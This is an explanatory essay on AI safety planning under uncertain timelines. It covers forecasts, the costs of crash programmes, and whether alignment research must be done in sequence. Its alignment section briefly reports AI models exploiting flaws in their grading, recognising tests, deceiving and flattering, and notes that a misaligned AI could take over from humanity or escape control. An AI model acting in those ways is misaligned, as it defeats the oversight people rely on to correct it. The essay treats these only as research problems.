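# Which AI safety preparations need long lead times and which can be compressed

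## The question, and how much time there may be

Preparing for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means having research results, trained people, public bodies, rules, agreements between states, and equipment in place before the most capable systems arrive. These take anywhere from months to decades to build, and extra money speeds up some a great deal but others hardly at all. Since nobody knows when such systems will arrive, a government, company or charity that wants to be ready has to work out which preparations must start early and which can safely wait.

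A company that wants a team to test its new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, can largely make up for a late start by spending more money. It can double the usual salary, hire testers away from rivals, use contractors until the permanent staff arrive, and rent the computing power the tests need. Some of the money will be wasted, but the team could plausibly be at work within months.

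The problem is harder when two rival states would each limit their most powerful AI systems if they could trust each other to do the same, because neither has much reason to take the other's word. A record of compliance might change that. Such a record could include inspectors being let into sites when they ask, a suspected violation turning out to have an innocent explanation, and a new government keeping its predecessor's promise. Money can pay for inspectors and their instruments, but it can't make elections come sooner or shorten the years needed to build the record.

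The lead time of a preparation is the calendar time from the decision to start it until it works. Its time floor is the shortest lead time possible with unlimited resources. A crash programme spends much more and accepts more waste to finish sooner. It can bring the lead time down towards the floor, but not below it. The testing team has a low floor, so its lead time depends mostly on the budget. Trust between rivals has a floor close to its ordinary lead time, so a crash programme would save little time.

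The planning window is the time between now and the moment when a preparation must already work. A preparation's floor is the shortest time it can take, however much is spent on it. If the window is *W* years and the floor is *F* years, the start can wait at most *W* − *F* years, and waiting that long means paying crash-program prices for all the work that follows. In a ten-year window, a preparation with a floor of six months can wait nine and a half years, and one with a floor of eight years can wait two. If the window turns out to be five years, it is already too late to finish the eight-year preparation in time.

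Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) includes a scenario in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027. In that scenario, people who work on AI safety would be fairly rich from investments in AI companies. They probably still could not spend most of the money well, because too little time would remain to start new projects or train new researchers.

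The preparations fall into six kinds. The first is alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers and users intend. ("Alignment" also means that property itself, and a misaligned system pursues other aims.) The second is a supply of trained people, who need years to gain their skills and on whom all the other kinds depend. The third is public institutions, such as regulators and state testing institutes, which need authority over companies as well as staff. The fourth is technical standards and laws, which set out what developers must do and how to check whether they have done it. The fifth is international agreements, which commit states to limits that none would accept alone. The sixth is physical equipment, including devices for checking that states keep such agreements and data centres secure enough to protect a powerful model from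 thieves. The rules, institutions and agreements that societies use to steer how AI is built and used are usually called AI governance.

### What AI systems can do in December 2026

The question is pressing because AI has improved fastest in the kinds of work used to build better AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by how many hours a human expert would need for the software tasks they can complete. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time at tasks of roughly twelve hours. A model released two and a half months before it had managed about five hours. By September, stronger models scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).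 AI has also solved open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. AI systems do less well on long, messy work whose results are hard to check, and so far they have had no large effect on economic output or employment.

### Forecasts of the arrival date

Forecasts of when AI will transform the world are called AI timelines. They are hard to compare because forecasters use different milestones. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress or, if misaligned, by taking over from humanity. His 2026 forecast has a median of 2038, with a 10% chance that transformative AI comes within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century.

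Ord compares this with the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress up to the end of that year. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work was 2030. The distribution peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord splits the same distribution by American presidential term, giving 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A planner who hears only "2030" will prepare for one of these cases and neglect the others, including the late ones in which, Ord argues, slow projects are worthwhile.

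Those numbers are already out of date. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publish regular updates, and his dates have moved earlier all year. One of their milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland still disagreed widely. Lifland's median that month was January 2030, and he gave a one in ten chance of a date after October 2070.

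It narrowed in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose to rely on alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to the milestone Ord had quoted.

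A METR investigation influenced them most. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their conclusion that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The staff guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

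Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour such a doubling would take. Overall capability is the product of the computing power used in training and the software improvements that get more out of each unit of it. If software alone produces the doubling, it has to improve more than twice as fast, and Cotra allows for two to three times. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, so that progress rises with the square root of each, labour must grow by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times, close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next by a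 growing factor, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

That relies heavily on one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The rate on the published index is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warn of possible modelling errors. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the pace they now infer, which is a reason both to take the news seriously and to be wary of what the repaired model predicts next. Their proviso about slowing down also matters, because they are calling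 for a pause in frontier development, which would lengthen the planning window.

Many informed people expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's median date for artificial general intelligence as 2050. The definition is demanding, since AI must outdo the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times what a human costs. The panel also answered in April and May, months before METR's investigation.

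### How earlier forecasts turned out

In October 2026, Todd scored eighteen months of AI predictions and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd himself had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, a bolder forecast than most, but models had passed that by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected AI to handle three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd counts this as done in September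 2026.

The record is less one-sided than that list suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a different group, whose median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. The one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasts can also overestimate progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on their own scenario's measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

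Todd's scoring is a reason to give the 2050 median less weight than the number of experts behind it would suggest. Several of the forecasts he found too slow came from the panel that produced that median, and he is a member of it. Underestimating progress over one year doesn't show that the panel is wrong about the next twenty-five, but it does make its late date less credible. Forecasters did well on the economy, where most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on output or jobs by now.

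### Whether capability sets the pace

That last result fits a different view of how much time there is. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that society will change more slowly, because people and organisations have to alter how they work before a new capability has much effect. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They treated AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which changed the world, rather than as a separate species with its own plans.

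Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Many people who expect superintelligence soon also expect it to cure nearly all diseases soon afterwards. The standard reply is that discovering drugs is only part of the work, and clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. Kapoor and colleagues think this reply is correct but incomplete. They want to know which parts of a trial have to be slow, whether simulation could replace some of the testing, and whether regulators could reorganise the process. They object equally to assuming that superintelligence will remove every such obstacle and to assuming that existing institutions are fixed and the technology must adapt to them.

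They also doubt that the usual measurements provide much evidence about AI automating its own development. Most tests use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and AI has advanced rapidly on those. They see a "growing chasm" on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. METR's doubling concerns well-specified tasks, so it is compatible with this result. The disagreement is about how much of AI research consists of problems with checkable answers. If most of it does, the fast forecasts can come true even if agents remain poor at open-ended research.

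They see alignment as one defence among several, and resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, as the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to be widely available, which would limit the value of plans that depend on keeping such models in a few hands.

If their argument is right, slow organisations delay AI's effects on hospitals, offices and labour markets, which leaves more time to prepare for those effects. But legislatures, regulators and treaty negotiators are slow too, so the preparations also take longer. Some dangers don't depend on how quickly organisations adapt. A model that can break into computer networks is dangerous from the day it exists, and a thief could copy and use it before any hospital or bank has adopted it. Protection against theft therefore has to work by the time the developer finishes training the model, while retraining schemes for office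 workers displaced by the same model may not be needed until years later.

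## What it costs to finish a project sooner

If a developer's security is ready three months after the model it should protect, thieves have three months to copy the model. The main ways to shorten such a delay are to add people, to start later steps before earlier ones have finished, and to try several approaches at once. All of them cost extra, and none of them helps if it speeds up a part of the project that doesn't determine the finish date.

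### The critical path

Some tasks in a project can't start until others have finished, so the tasks form chains. The longest chain is called the critical path, and it determines how long the whole project takes. Suppose a government sets up a laboratory to test AI models. It needs six months to recruit staff and three more to train them. Meanwhile, builders spend five months preparing a secure building, and technicians then spend two months installing computers. The staff are ready after nine months and the computers after seven. A trial run needs both and takes one month, so the laboratory opens after ten months.

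Paying the builders to finish three months early would achieve nothing, because the building would stand empty. If the government recruits in two months instead of six, the staff are ready after five months, but the computers aren't ready until the end of the seventh, so the laboratory opens only two months sooner. To save more time, the government has to pay to speed up the building work as well as the staffing. The more time a manager tries to save, the more tasks have to be sped up at once, which is one reason each extra month saved costs more than the last.

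### Adding people

The best-known warning against adding people to speed up a project is Brooks's law, which says that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, drew on his time managing IBM's mainframe operating system OS/360, which came out late and cost several times the estimate. He thought managers naturally add staff when a schedule slips, and that they confuse effort with progress when they count work in man-months, as though ten people could do in one month what one person does in ten.

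Newcomers produce little until they have learned the project, and the people who teach them have to stop their own work. A larger team also needs more coordination. If each of *n* people has to keep in touch with everyone else, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of ten has 45 pairs and a team of twenty has 190.

Brooks admitted that his law was an outrageous oversimplification. A critic writing in Communications of the ACM (2019) called it a description of bad management, relying on Steve McConnell's 2006 book on software estimation, which compares published studies and cost models. The studies and models differ on how much a given time saving costs, but they agree that extra money and staff can shorten a well-estimated schedule by at most 25%. A twelve-month project could therefore finish in nine months but not in six. Brooks's law is about projects that are already late, whereas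 the 25% limit is about projects in general, so he and his critic are partly discussing different cases. The studies measured human programmers before AI agents could write code, so the limit may not hold where AI does most of the programming.

Researchers have studied how coordination affects output in open-source projects, whose public records show who changed what and when. Scholtes and colleagues examined 58 of them, with more than 580,000 changes by over 30,000 contributors. They found that output per developer fell as teams grew, and attributed part of the fall to coordination. Researchers can estimate this part from how often developers have to edit other people's code, as *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) explains. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) covers the opposing view, that total output grows faster than the team.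 Scholtes and colleagues chose large projects from among the hundred most popular on the code-hosting site GitHub, while their opponents drew 164 projects at random.

More recent work mostly supports Scholtes. In *Oops!... I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) extracted the data with four independent tools and found that larger teams were less productive with all four. The literature reviews covered in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) found slight to moderate harm from team size. Teams did better when a few developers did most of the work and integrated occasional contributions from everyone else.

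These studies compare large teams with small ones, so they support Brooks's reasoning about coordination but don't test what happens when a late project adds staff. A larger team can also finish sooner even if each member produces less. If doubling a team of ten cuts each member's output by 30%, the twenty people still do the work of fourteen. The project takes 29% less time and costs 43% more, which may be worth it for a preparation with a deadline.

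### Overlapping steps

A manager can also start a step before the one it depends on has finished. Suppose engineers need six months to design a device and a factory needs six months to build it. If the factory starts when the design is half done, the whole project takes nine months instead of twelve, but the factory is working from unfinished drawings. If there is a 40% chance that a late design change forces the factory to redo $5 million of work, the overlap costs $2 million on average. If the change happens, the project also loses some of the time it had saved.

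Starting the factory even earlier would mean relying on rougher drawings, so changes would be larger and more likely. Managers accept this risk when delay would do more harm than the waste. The American government did so with Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to make Covid-19 vaccines before trials had shown that they worked.

### Trying several approaches at once

Researchers often don't know which approach will work. Thomas Edison is said to have tested 1,600 materials before he found a good filament for his light bulb. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) calculates the cost of running such tests in parallel. In its basic model, every approach costs the same, takes one period and has the same chance of success, *p*. With *N* approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, so ten approaches with a 20% chance each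 give an 89% chance of success.

Researchers who run all ten at once get their answer after one period but pay for all ten. If they run them one after another, they can stop at the first success and avoid paying for the rest. The table applies Scherer's formulas to this case and includes two intermediate schedules.

| Approaches per period | Longest possible duration (periods) | Average duration (periods) | Average number of approaches paid for |
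|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Trying a few approaches at once adds little cost, but the last reductions in time are the most expensive. Going from one approach at a time to two saves two periods on average and adds only the cost of half an approach. Two rounds of five approaches cost a third less than one round of ten and take only a third of a period longer on average.

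Speed also costs more when the project needs a high chance of success. Scherer compared running everything in one period with spreading the same work over 25. The fast schedule cost about 1.4 times as much for a 50% chance of success and about 4.3 times as much for a 99% chance. This is a problem for safety work, where a 50% chance is rarely good enough.

Relaxing the model's assumptions mostly makes haste look worse. Researchers who try approaches one at a time can use each failure to choose the next approach better, which they can't do if they start them all at once. Teams working at the same time may exchange ideas, though, and if several succeed, there is a choice of solutions. Scherer doubted that such gains would usually outweigh the costs. He concluded that the right amount of duplication depends on how much each period saved is worth. If a solution is worthless after a certain date,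 it makes sense to pay for a great deal of duplication, as the Manhattan Project did when it pursued several routes to an atomic bomb at once. But even unlimited duplication can't produce an answer in less time than one approach takes.

### Amdahl's law

Every project has some steps that nobody can divide or hurry. A year-long trial takes a year, and Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl made an argument about how much such steps limit computers that share a task among many processors, and the same arithmetic applies to projects. Let *s* be the share of the original duration that goes on serial work, and suppose that everything else becomes *k* times faster. The project as a whole then becomes faster by a factor of

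1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

which can never exceed 1/*s*. Take a ten-month project with two months of serial work, so that *s* is 0.2. Doing the other eight months' work four times faster brings the total down to four months. Ten times faster gives 2.8 months, and a hundred times faster gives just under 2.1. The project can't take less than two months, and that is its time floor.

Once the rest of the work is ten times faster, raising that to a hundred times saves only about three more weeks, while halving the serial work would save a month. So when labour is very cheap and fast, whether it comes from people or AI, the serial steps are the main thing to work on. Amdahl's law treats the length of those steps as fixed, but in a real project it may be possible to redesign them, which is why Kapoor and colleagues ask which parts of a clinical trial really have to be slow.

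### How cost rises near the time floor

Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, studied how the cost of a project depends on its duration. A single formula can describe the whole relationship:

*C* = *V* · exp(*φ* / (*t*/*α* − 1))

Here *C* is the cost of finishing in time *t*, *α* is the time floor, *V* is the cost without haste, and *φ* sets how steeply the cost climbs. When *t* is many times the floor, the exponent is close to zero and the cost is close to *V*. As *t* falls towards the floor, the exponent and the cost grow without limit.

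The time-cost elasticity is the percentage by which cost rises when the duration is cut by one percent. Differentiating the formula gives an elasticity of *φ*(*t*/*α*) / (*t*/*α* − 1)², which also grows without limit as the duration approaches the floor. The table shows both for a project with a floor of 12 months and a *φ* of 0.5.

| Duration (months) | Cost as a multiple of *V* | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
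| 36 | 1.28 | 0.4 |
| 24 | 1.65 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 2.72 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 7.39 | 10.0 |

Cutting the project from 36 months to 24 costs an extra 3% of *V* for each month saved. Cutting it from 18 to 15 costs more than one and a half times *V* per month, about fifty times as much.

The table also shows how waiting raises the cost. Suppose this project has to be ready in 24 months. To finish on time, a planner who starts today pays 1.65 times *V*, one who waits six months pays 2.72 times *V*, and one who waits nine months pays 7.39 times *V*. After a twelve-month delay, the project can't be finished on time at any price, and a planner with a limited budget will be unable to afford it well before then.

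### What the measurements show

The numbers in that example are invented, and real ones are hard to measure because companies seldom do the same project twice at different speeds. *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) relied on managers' estimates for 29 new products. It studied what raises or lowers the elasticity, and compared each project's actual duration with the duration that would have maximized expected profit.

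Teece studied twenty projects in which companies set up factories abroad with American technology, and found that finishing sooner cost more. Each one percent cut in time raised costs by a larger percentage when nobody had yet used the technology commercially, and for large projects and larger firms. Most preparations for advanced AI are new in this sense, so speeding them up may raise costs more than speeding up the construction of an ordinary factory. But Teece's sample was small, and the managers in Mansfield's study were partly guessing about schedules they had never tried.

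Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time Compression (Dis)economies*, used far more data and found the opposite for most projects. They estimated elasticities for 459 oil and gas investment projects worldwide between 1997 and 2010. On average, finishing a month sooner would have cut a project's cost by $6.3 million. About 88% of the projects had a negative elasticity, meaning they could have been both faster and cheaper, while the other 12% would have cost more to finish sooner.

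Teece's curve can still be right if it describes well-run projects. A badly run project costs more than it has to for the time it takes, so its managers can cut both time and cost until they reach the curve. Slow projects waste money, for example when crews wait for parts while the firm keeps paying wages, rent and interest. The software studies in McConnell's book fit this. They all find that finishing sooner than the best schedule costs more, and some find that finishing later does too. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida don't deny that haste can be expensive, but they think it is a less common problem than earlier researchers had assumed.

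In their data, more efficient use of time was associated with experienced managers, spending on research, and rich and stable host countries. It was also associated with larger firms, which seems at odds with Teece's finding that larger firms pay more for speed. One possible explanation is that large firms have already removed most of their slack, so speeding up further raises their costs steeply.

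Finishing sooner may save less than it appears to, because legal disputes and design faults make projects both late and expensive, and a manager who simply ordered an earlier finish wouldn't avoid either. Oil and gas firms also have long experience of building such facilities. Mansfield's *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* suggests that this experience matters. Japanese firms tended to be quicker and cheaper than American ones at introducing new products and processes when the technology came from outside the firm, but not when they had developed it themselves.

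Even with those doubts, the oil and gas results are good evidence that a project's usual duration is a poor guide to the shortest time it could take. Much ordinary delay is idle time, as when a job offer waits two months for a signature or an order waits for the next budget. Removing it costs little and may save money. Before paying for a crash programme, a planner who hears that something "takes three years" should find out how much of that time anyone spends working on it. The evidence is weaker for research that nobody has done before, because planners have less experience to show them which delays are avoidable.

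### Stocks that take time to build

Some things take a long time to build even when nobody wastes any. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, explain why by comparing a firm's stock of know-how to the water in a bathtub. Research spending is the flow from the tap, and knowledge going out of date is a leak. A manager can change the spending at once, but the stock of know-how changes only gradually.

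Putting in effort at a faster rate often wastes more of it. Dierickx and Cool call this a time compression diseconomy, meaning that the same total effort builds less when it is squeezed into a shorter time. Business students may learn less in a one-year course than in a two-year one, even if the school doubles everything except the time. Research spending kept up for several years likewise tends to add more know-how than spending at twice the rate for half as long. Dierickx and Cool also tell of an American visitor who could easily match the soil, seed, watering and mowing behind a British lord's fine lawn, but the lord says he would have to keep it up for five centuries.

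An entry in the *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management* traces these costs to three features of how stocks build up: how productive the spending is, how long each cycle of the process takes, and how much an organisation can absorb at once. The last two are the hardest to change by spending more. An organisation that runs one exercise a year can learn from only three in three years, and a team of ten can't absorb a hundred recruits in a month.

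There is less evidence for these diseconomies than their fame suggests. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) points out that researchers had done little to explain or demonstrate them. Some support comes from *Time compression diseconomies in foreign expansion* (2014), which reports that foreign subsidiaries were less likely to survive when companies set them up in quick succession. The effect was stronger in uncertain conditions and where companies had little chance to learn from others' experience, both of which are common when people prepare for something new. Dierickx and Cool note that many stocks don't show these diseconomies, and the oil and gas results suggest the same.

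Money is least useful for acquiring assets that build up over time and that nobody sells. A business school known for its teaching can't buy a reputation for research, and a company can't hire a new programmer who already knows its systems. Customers learn to trust a company through a history of honest dealing, and rival states learn to trust each other the same way.

How fast a stock grows also depends on the stocks a firm already has. A firm with a lot of know-how often finds it easier to gain more, and a shortage of one stock can slow the growth of another, for example when a company has too few service staff to hear what its customers want. A small early start can therefore make a later expansion faster. But stocks decay without upkeep. If know-how loses a fifth of its value each year, only about half is left after three years without new work, so anyone who builds it well before it is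 needed has to plan to maintain it until then.

Sometimes one stock can substitute for another. Xerox had an extensive network for servicing its copiers, which a rival would have needed a long time to match. Canon used its research skills to design copiers that needed less servicing, which made part of Xerox's network obsolete. A planner who can't build a stock in time can look for a design that needs less of it.

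## Alignment research: which parts must be done in sequence

The more of alignment research is serial work, in which each stage has to wait for the one before, the less money can speed it up. Nobody has measured how much of it is serial, and much of the argument about this goes back to a 2022 toy model by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

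### Soares's toy model

Soares supposes that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into pieces that take one person five years each, so 180 people could do them all in five years. The other 100 person-years form four pieces of 25 years each. Four people can work on these at the same time, but each piece still takes at least 25 years.

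Ten researchers would need 100 years to finish the whole project, twenty would need 50, and forty would need 25. Adding more than forty would finish the parallel work earlier but not the project. As Amdahl's law predicts, the project can't take less than 25 years, because a tenth of the work must be done in sequence and takes that long however many researchers there are.

Suppose AGI is 26 years away and forty researchers who start today will finish the work in 25. They should refuse a trade in which a discovery brings AGI two years closer but gives them all 900 person-years of parallel work at once. The trade would leave them 24 years for serial work that takes 25, and they would have finished the parallel work in time anyway.

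Soares was answering researchers who said their work did good on balance because it advanced alignment more than it advanced AI's capabilities. He thought they were giving up scarce serial time for parallel work that wasn't limiting progress.

The result depends heavily on when AGI arrives. Losing two years prevents the serial work from being finished in time only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If AGI is forty years away, there is still enough time after the loss, and if it is ten years away, there was never enough. Someone who thought every date in the next fifty years equally likely would put the chance of finishing in time at 50% before the trade and 46% after it. Four percentage points is a lot when failure could mean catastrophe, but it is much less than the certain loss in Soares's example.

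Many current forecasts put transformative AI well within 25 years. If Soares's invented numbers were true, the four long pieces would come too late in most of the futures those forecasts describe, and only delaying AI development, not adding researchers, would help. Soares accepts something like this, since when he imagines humanity succeeding, he mostly imagines it having more time than he expects.

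### Observations and concepts

Soares generally expected research to be easier to do in parallel the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave. A thousand people can test a thousand copies of a model at once and pool what they find. If tools for looking inside models became good enough, many researchers could work together on how an artificial mind thinks, and this work might make up most of the total labour, though he doubted that the tools would become that good.

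Research is more serial when it needs new concepts. Soares thinks that general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, for example, each required someone to withdraw for years and rework the basic ideas. He also thinks that fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, until students who learned those concepts become skilled enough to see where they fail while still young enough to replace them. He sees this in the history of mathematical analysis and quantum physics. If alignment needs three rounds of such replacement, even 25 years would be fast.

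These examples are good evidence that conceptual progress has been slow, but weaker evidence that it had to be slow. Few physicists were working on gravity when Einstein was, so we can't infer much from his case about how a large, well-funded field would have done. AI's recent successes in mathematics don't settle whether conceptual progress has to be slow, because solving a stated problem is different from finding the right way to state one.

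Soares later added that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new researcher with the vision to lead pursues a new direction. The research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, and Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, did nothing to speed each other up, and later leaders didn't speed up either one. Assistants and like-minded colleagues might double a leader's pace. Soares tried several ways to get leaders to work in the same direction, but none worked.

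If every research direction led to a solution after exactly 30 years, a hundred new leaders would save no time. Soares admits that some directions take longer than others, so new leaders help a little. If each direction takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely, one leader needs 30 years on average. The first success comes after an average of 24 years with four leaders and 22 years with nine. Extra leaders are more valuable if most directions fail, because then they raise the chance that anyone succeeds, as in Scherer's model of parallel approaches.

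### Where critics disagree

Christiano doubts that safety research is less divisible than other AI research, and Soares's argument depends on that difference. If building AGI also involves long serial chains, adding some parallel work on capabilities hardly brings AGI closer, and alignment researchers lose little time. Adding that work is a bad trade only when parallel work can speed up AGI but not alignment. AI companies have sped up progress on capabilities with computing power and, lately, AI labour, which gives Soares some support. There is no comparable measure of progress in alignment, so the comparison remains a matter of judgement.

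Christiano was unsure for a long time whether faster AI progress is harmful. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) records that he was highly uncertain about the overall effect, because faster progress might leave society less prepared but AI might also help against other threats to humanity's survival. By November 2026 he wanted AI companies to pause work on better algorithms, as he told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He wanted the pause to last until the companies could protect their models and research secrets from theft, a different reason from Soares's.

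Other critics note that engineering has sped up enormously in wartime. Defenders of Soares's view reply that wartime engineers knew roughly what they were trying to build, whereas nobody can yet say, even in principle, what aligning an AGI would involve. These defenders agree that once somebody can, many engineers could work on it at once. Parts of alignment have already reached that stage. Researchers now have benchmarks for failures such as deception and flattery, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude, working autonomously, found training fixes for all ten kinds of failure it was given.

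The serial work may also be unnecessary. Soares assumes that safety requires a deep theory of how minds work. Rougher methods, learned by trial and error, might be good enough for each generation of models, provided developers improve them before building the next. Christiano now expects something like this to work for a while. He thinks better grading of models' work, and fixes for their tendency to exploit flaws in the grading, will help for the next few generations. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will find the rest of the solution.

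Some questions can't be studied until the systems that raise them exist. In 2015 nobody could have tested how a language model behaves when it recognises that it is being tested, because no model could recognise a test. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are pretty well aligned but that he remains very worried about future ones. If the hardest problems appear only in those later models, alignment research can't be finished early, however many people work on it.

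Soares has heard this used as an argument for building advanced AI sooner, so that researchers have something to study. He replies that little time will be left by then, because several developers will be close to the same discoveries, secrets will leak, and excited people will persuade themselves that it is safe to go on. Many more researchers would probably join the work then, but they would add person-years without adding calendar years. Both sides can accept that whatever researchers will need to study a dangerous model, such as trained staff and tools for inspecting it, should be ready before the model is.

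### Trammell's limit on parallel research

Soares takes the length of the serial work as given. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch AI asks how technology might change that length.

Trammell starts from the fact that two copies of the same discovery are worth no more than one. Extra researchers therefore speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. He calls the means of doing this parallelization technology. Examples include a simulator accurate enough for a factory to test many changes to its production line at once, and software that coordinates a team of AI agents.

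Most economic models of automated research have no upper limit on speed. Doubling the number of researchers always makes progress faster by the same proportion, however many there are already. In Trammell's model, the research effort that counts, *E*, is whichever of two things is scarcer:

*E* = min(*R*, *P*)

*R* is the supply of research inputs, such as people, AI agents and computing power. *P* is the amount of these inputs that a field can use with the available parallelization technology. If a field can coordinate 500 researchers, another 500 add nothing until its coordination methods improve.

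Progress also depends on how hard new ideas are to find. In a simplified version of the model, its speed is *E*/*D*, where *D* is the effort each further advance takes. *D* rises as technology improves and the easy ideas run out. Once AI automates AI research, *R* could grow very quickly, because better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Trammell distinguishes three cases for what happens next, depending on *P*. The table illustrates them with invented numbers. *R* and *P* start equal, and then *R* grows sixteenfold while *D* doubles.

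| Growth of parallelization technology | Growth of *P* | Speed of progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as research inputs | 16 times | 8 times the starting speed |
| Slower than research inputs, faster than difficulty | 4 times | 2 times the starting speed |
| As fast as difficulty | 2 times | Unchanged |

When *P* keeps up with *R*, the limit has no effect, and progress accelerates as the usual models predict. When *P* grows more slowly than *R* but faster than *D*, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. When *P* only keeps pace with *D*, technology improves at a steady rate. Automation may raise that rate once, because AI agents can share code and experiment logs without years of training, but it doesn't lead to continued acceleration.

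Trammell identifies two bottlenecks in AI research. The first is that some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment requires faster chips or some other technical advance. The second is coordination, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. Copies of the same model tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Soares's researchers have the opposite problem, because they think too differently to combine their efforts.

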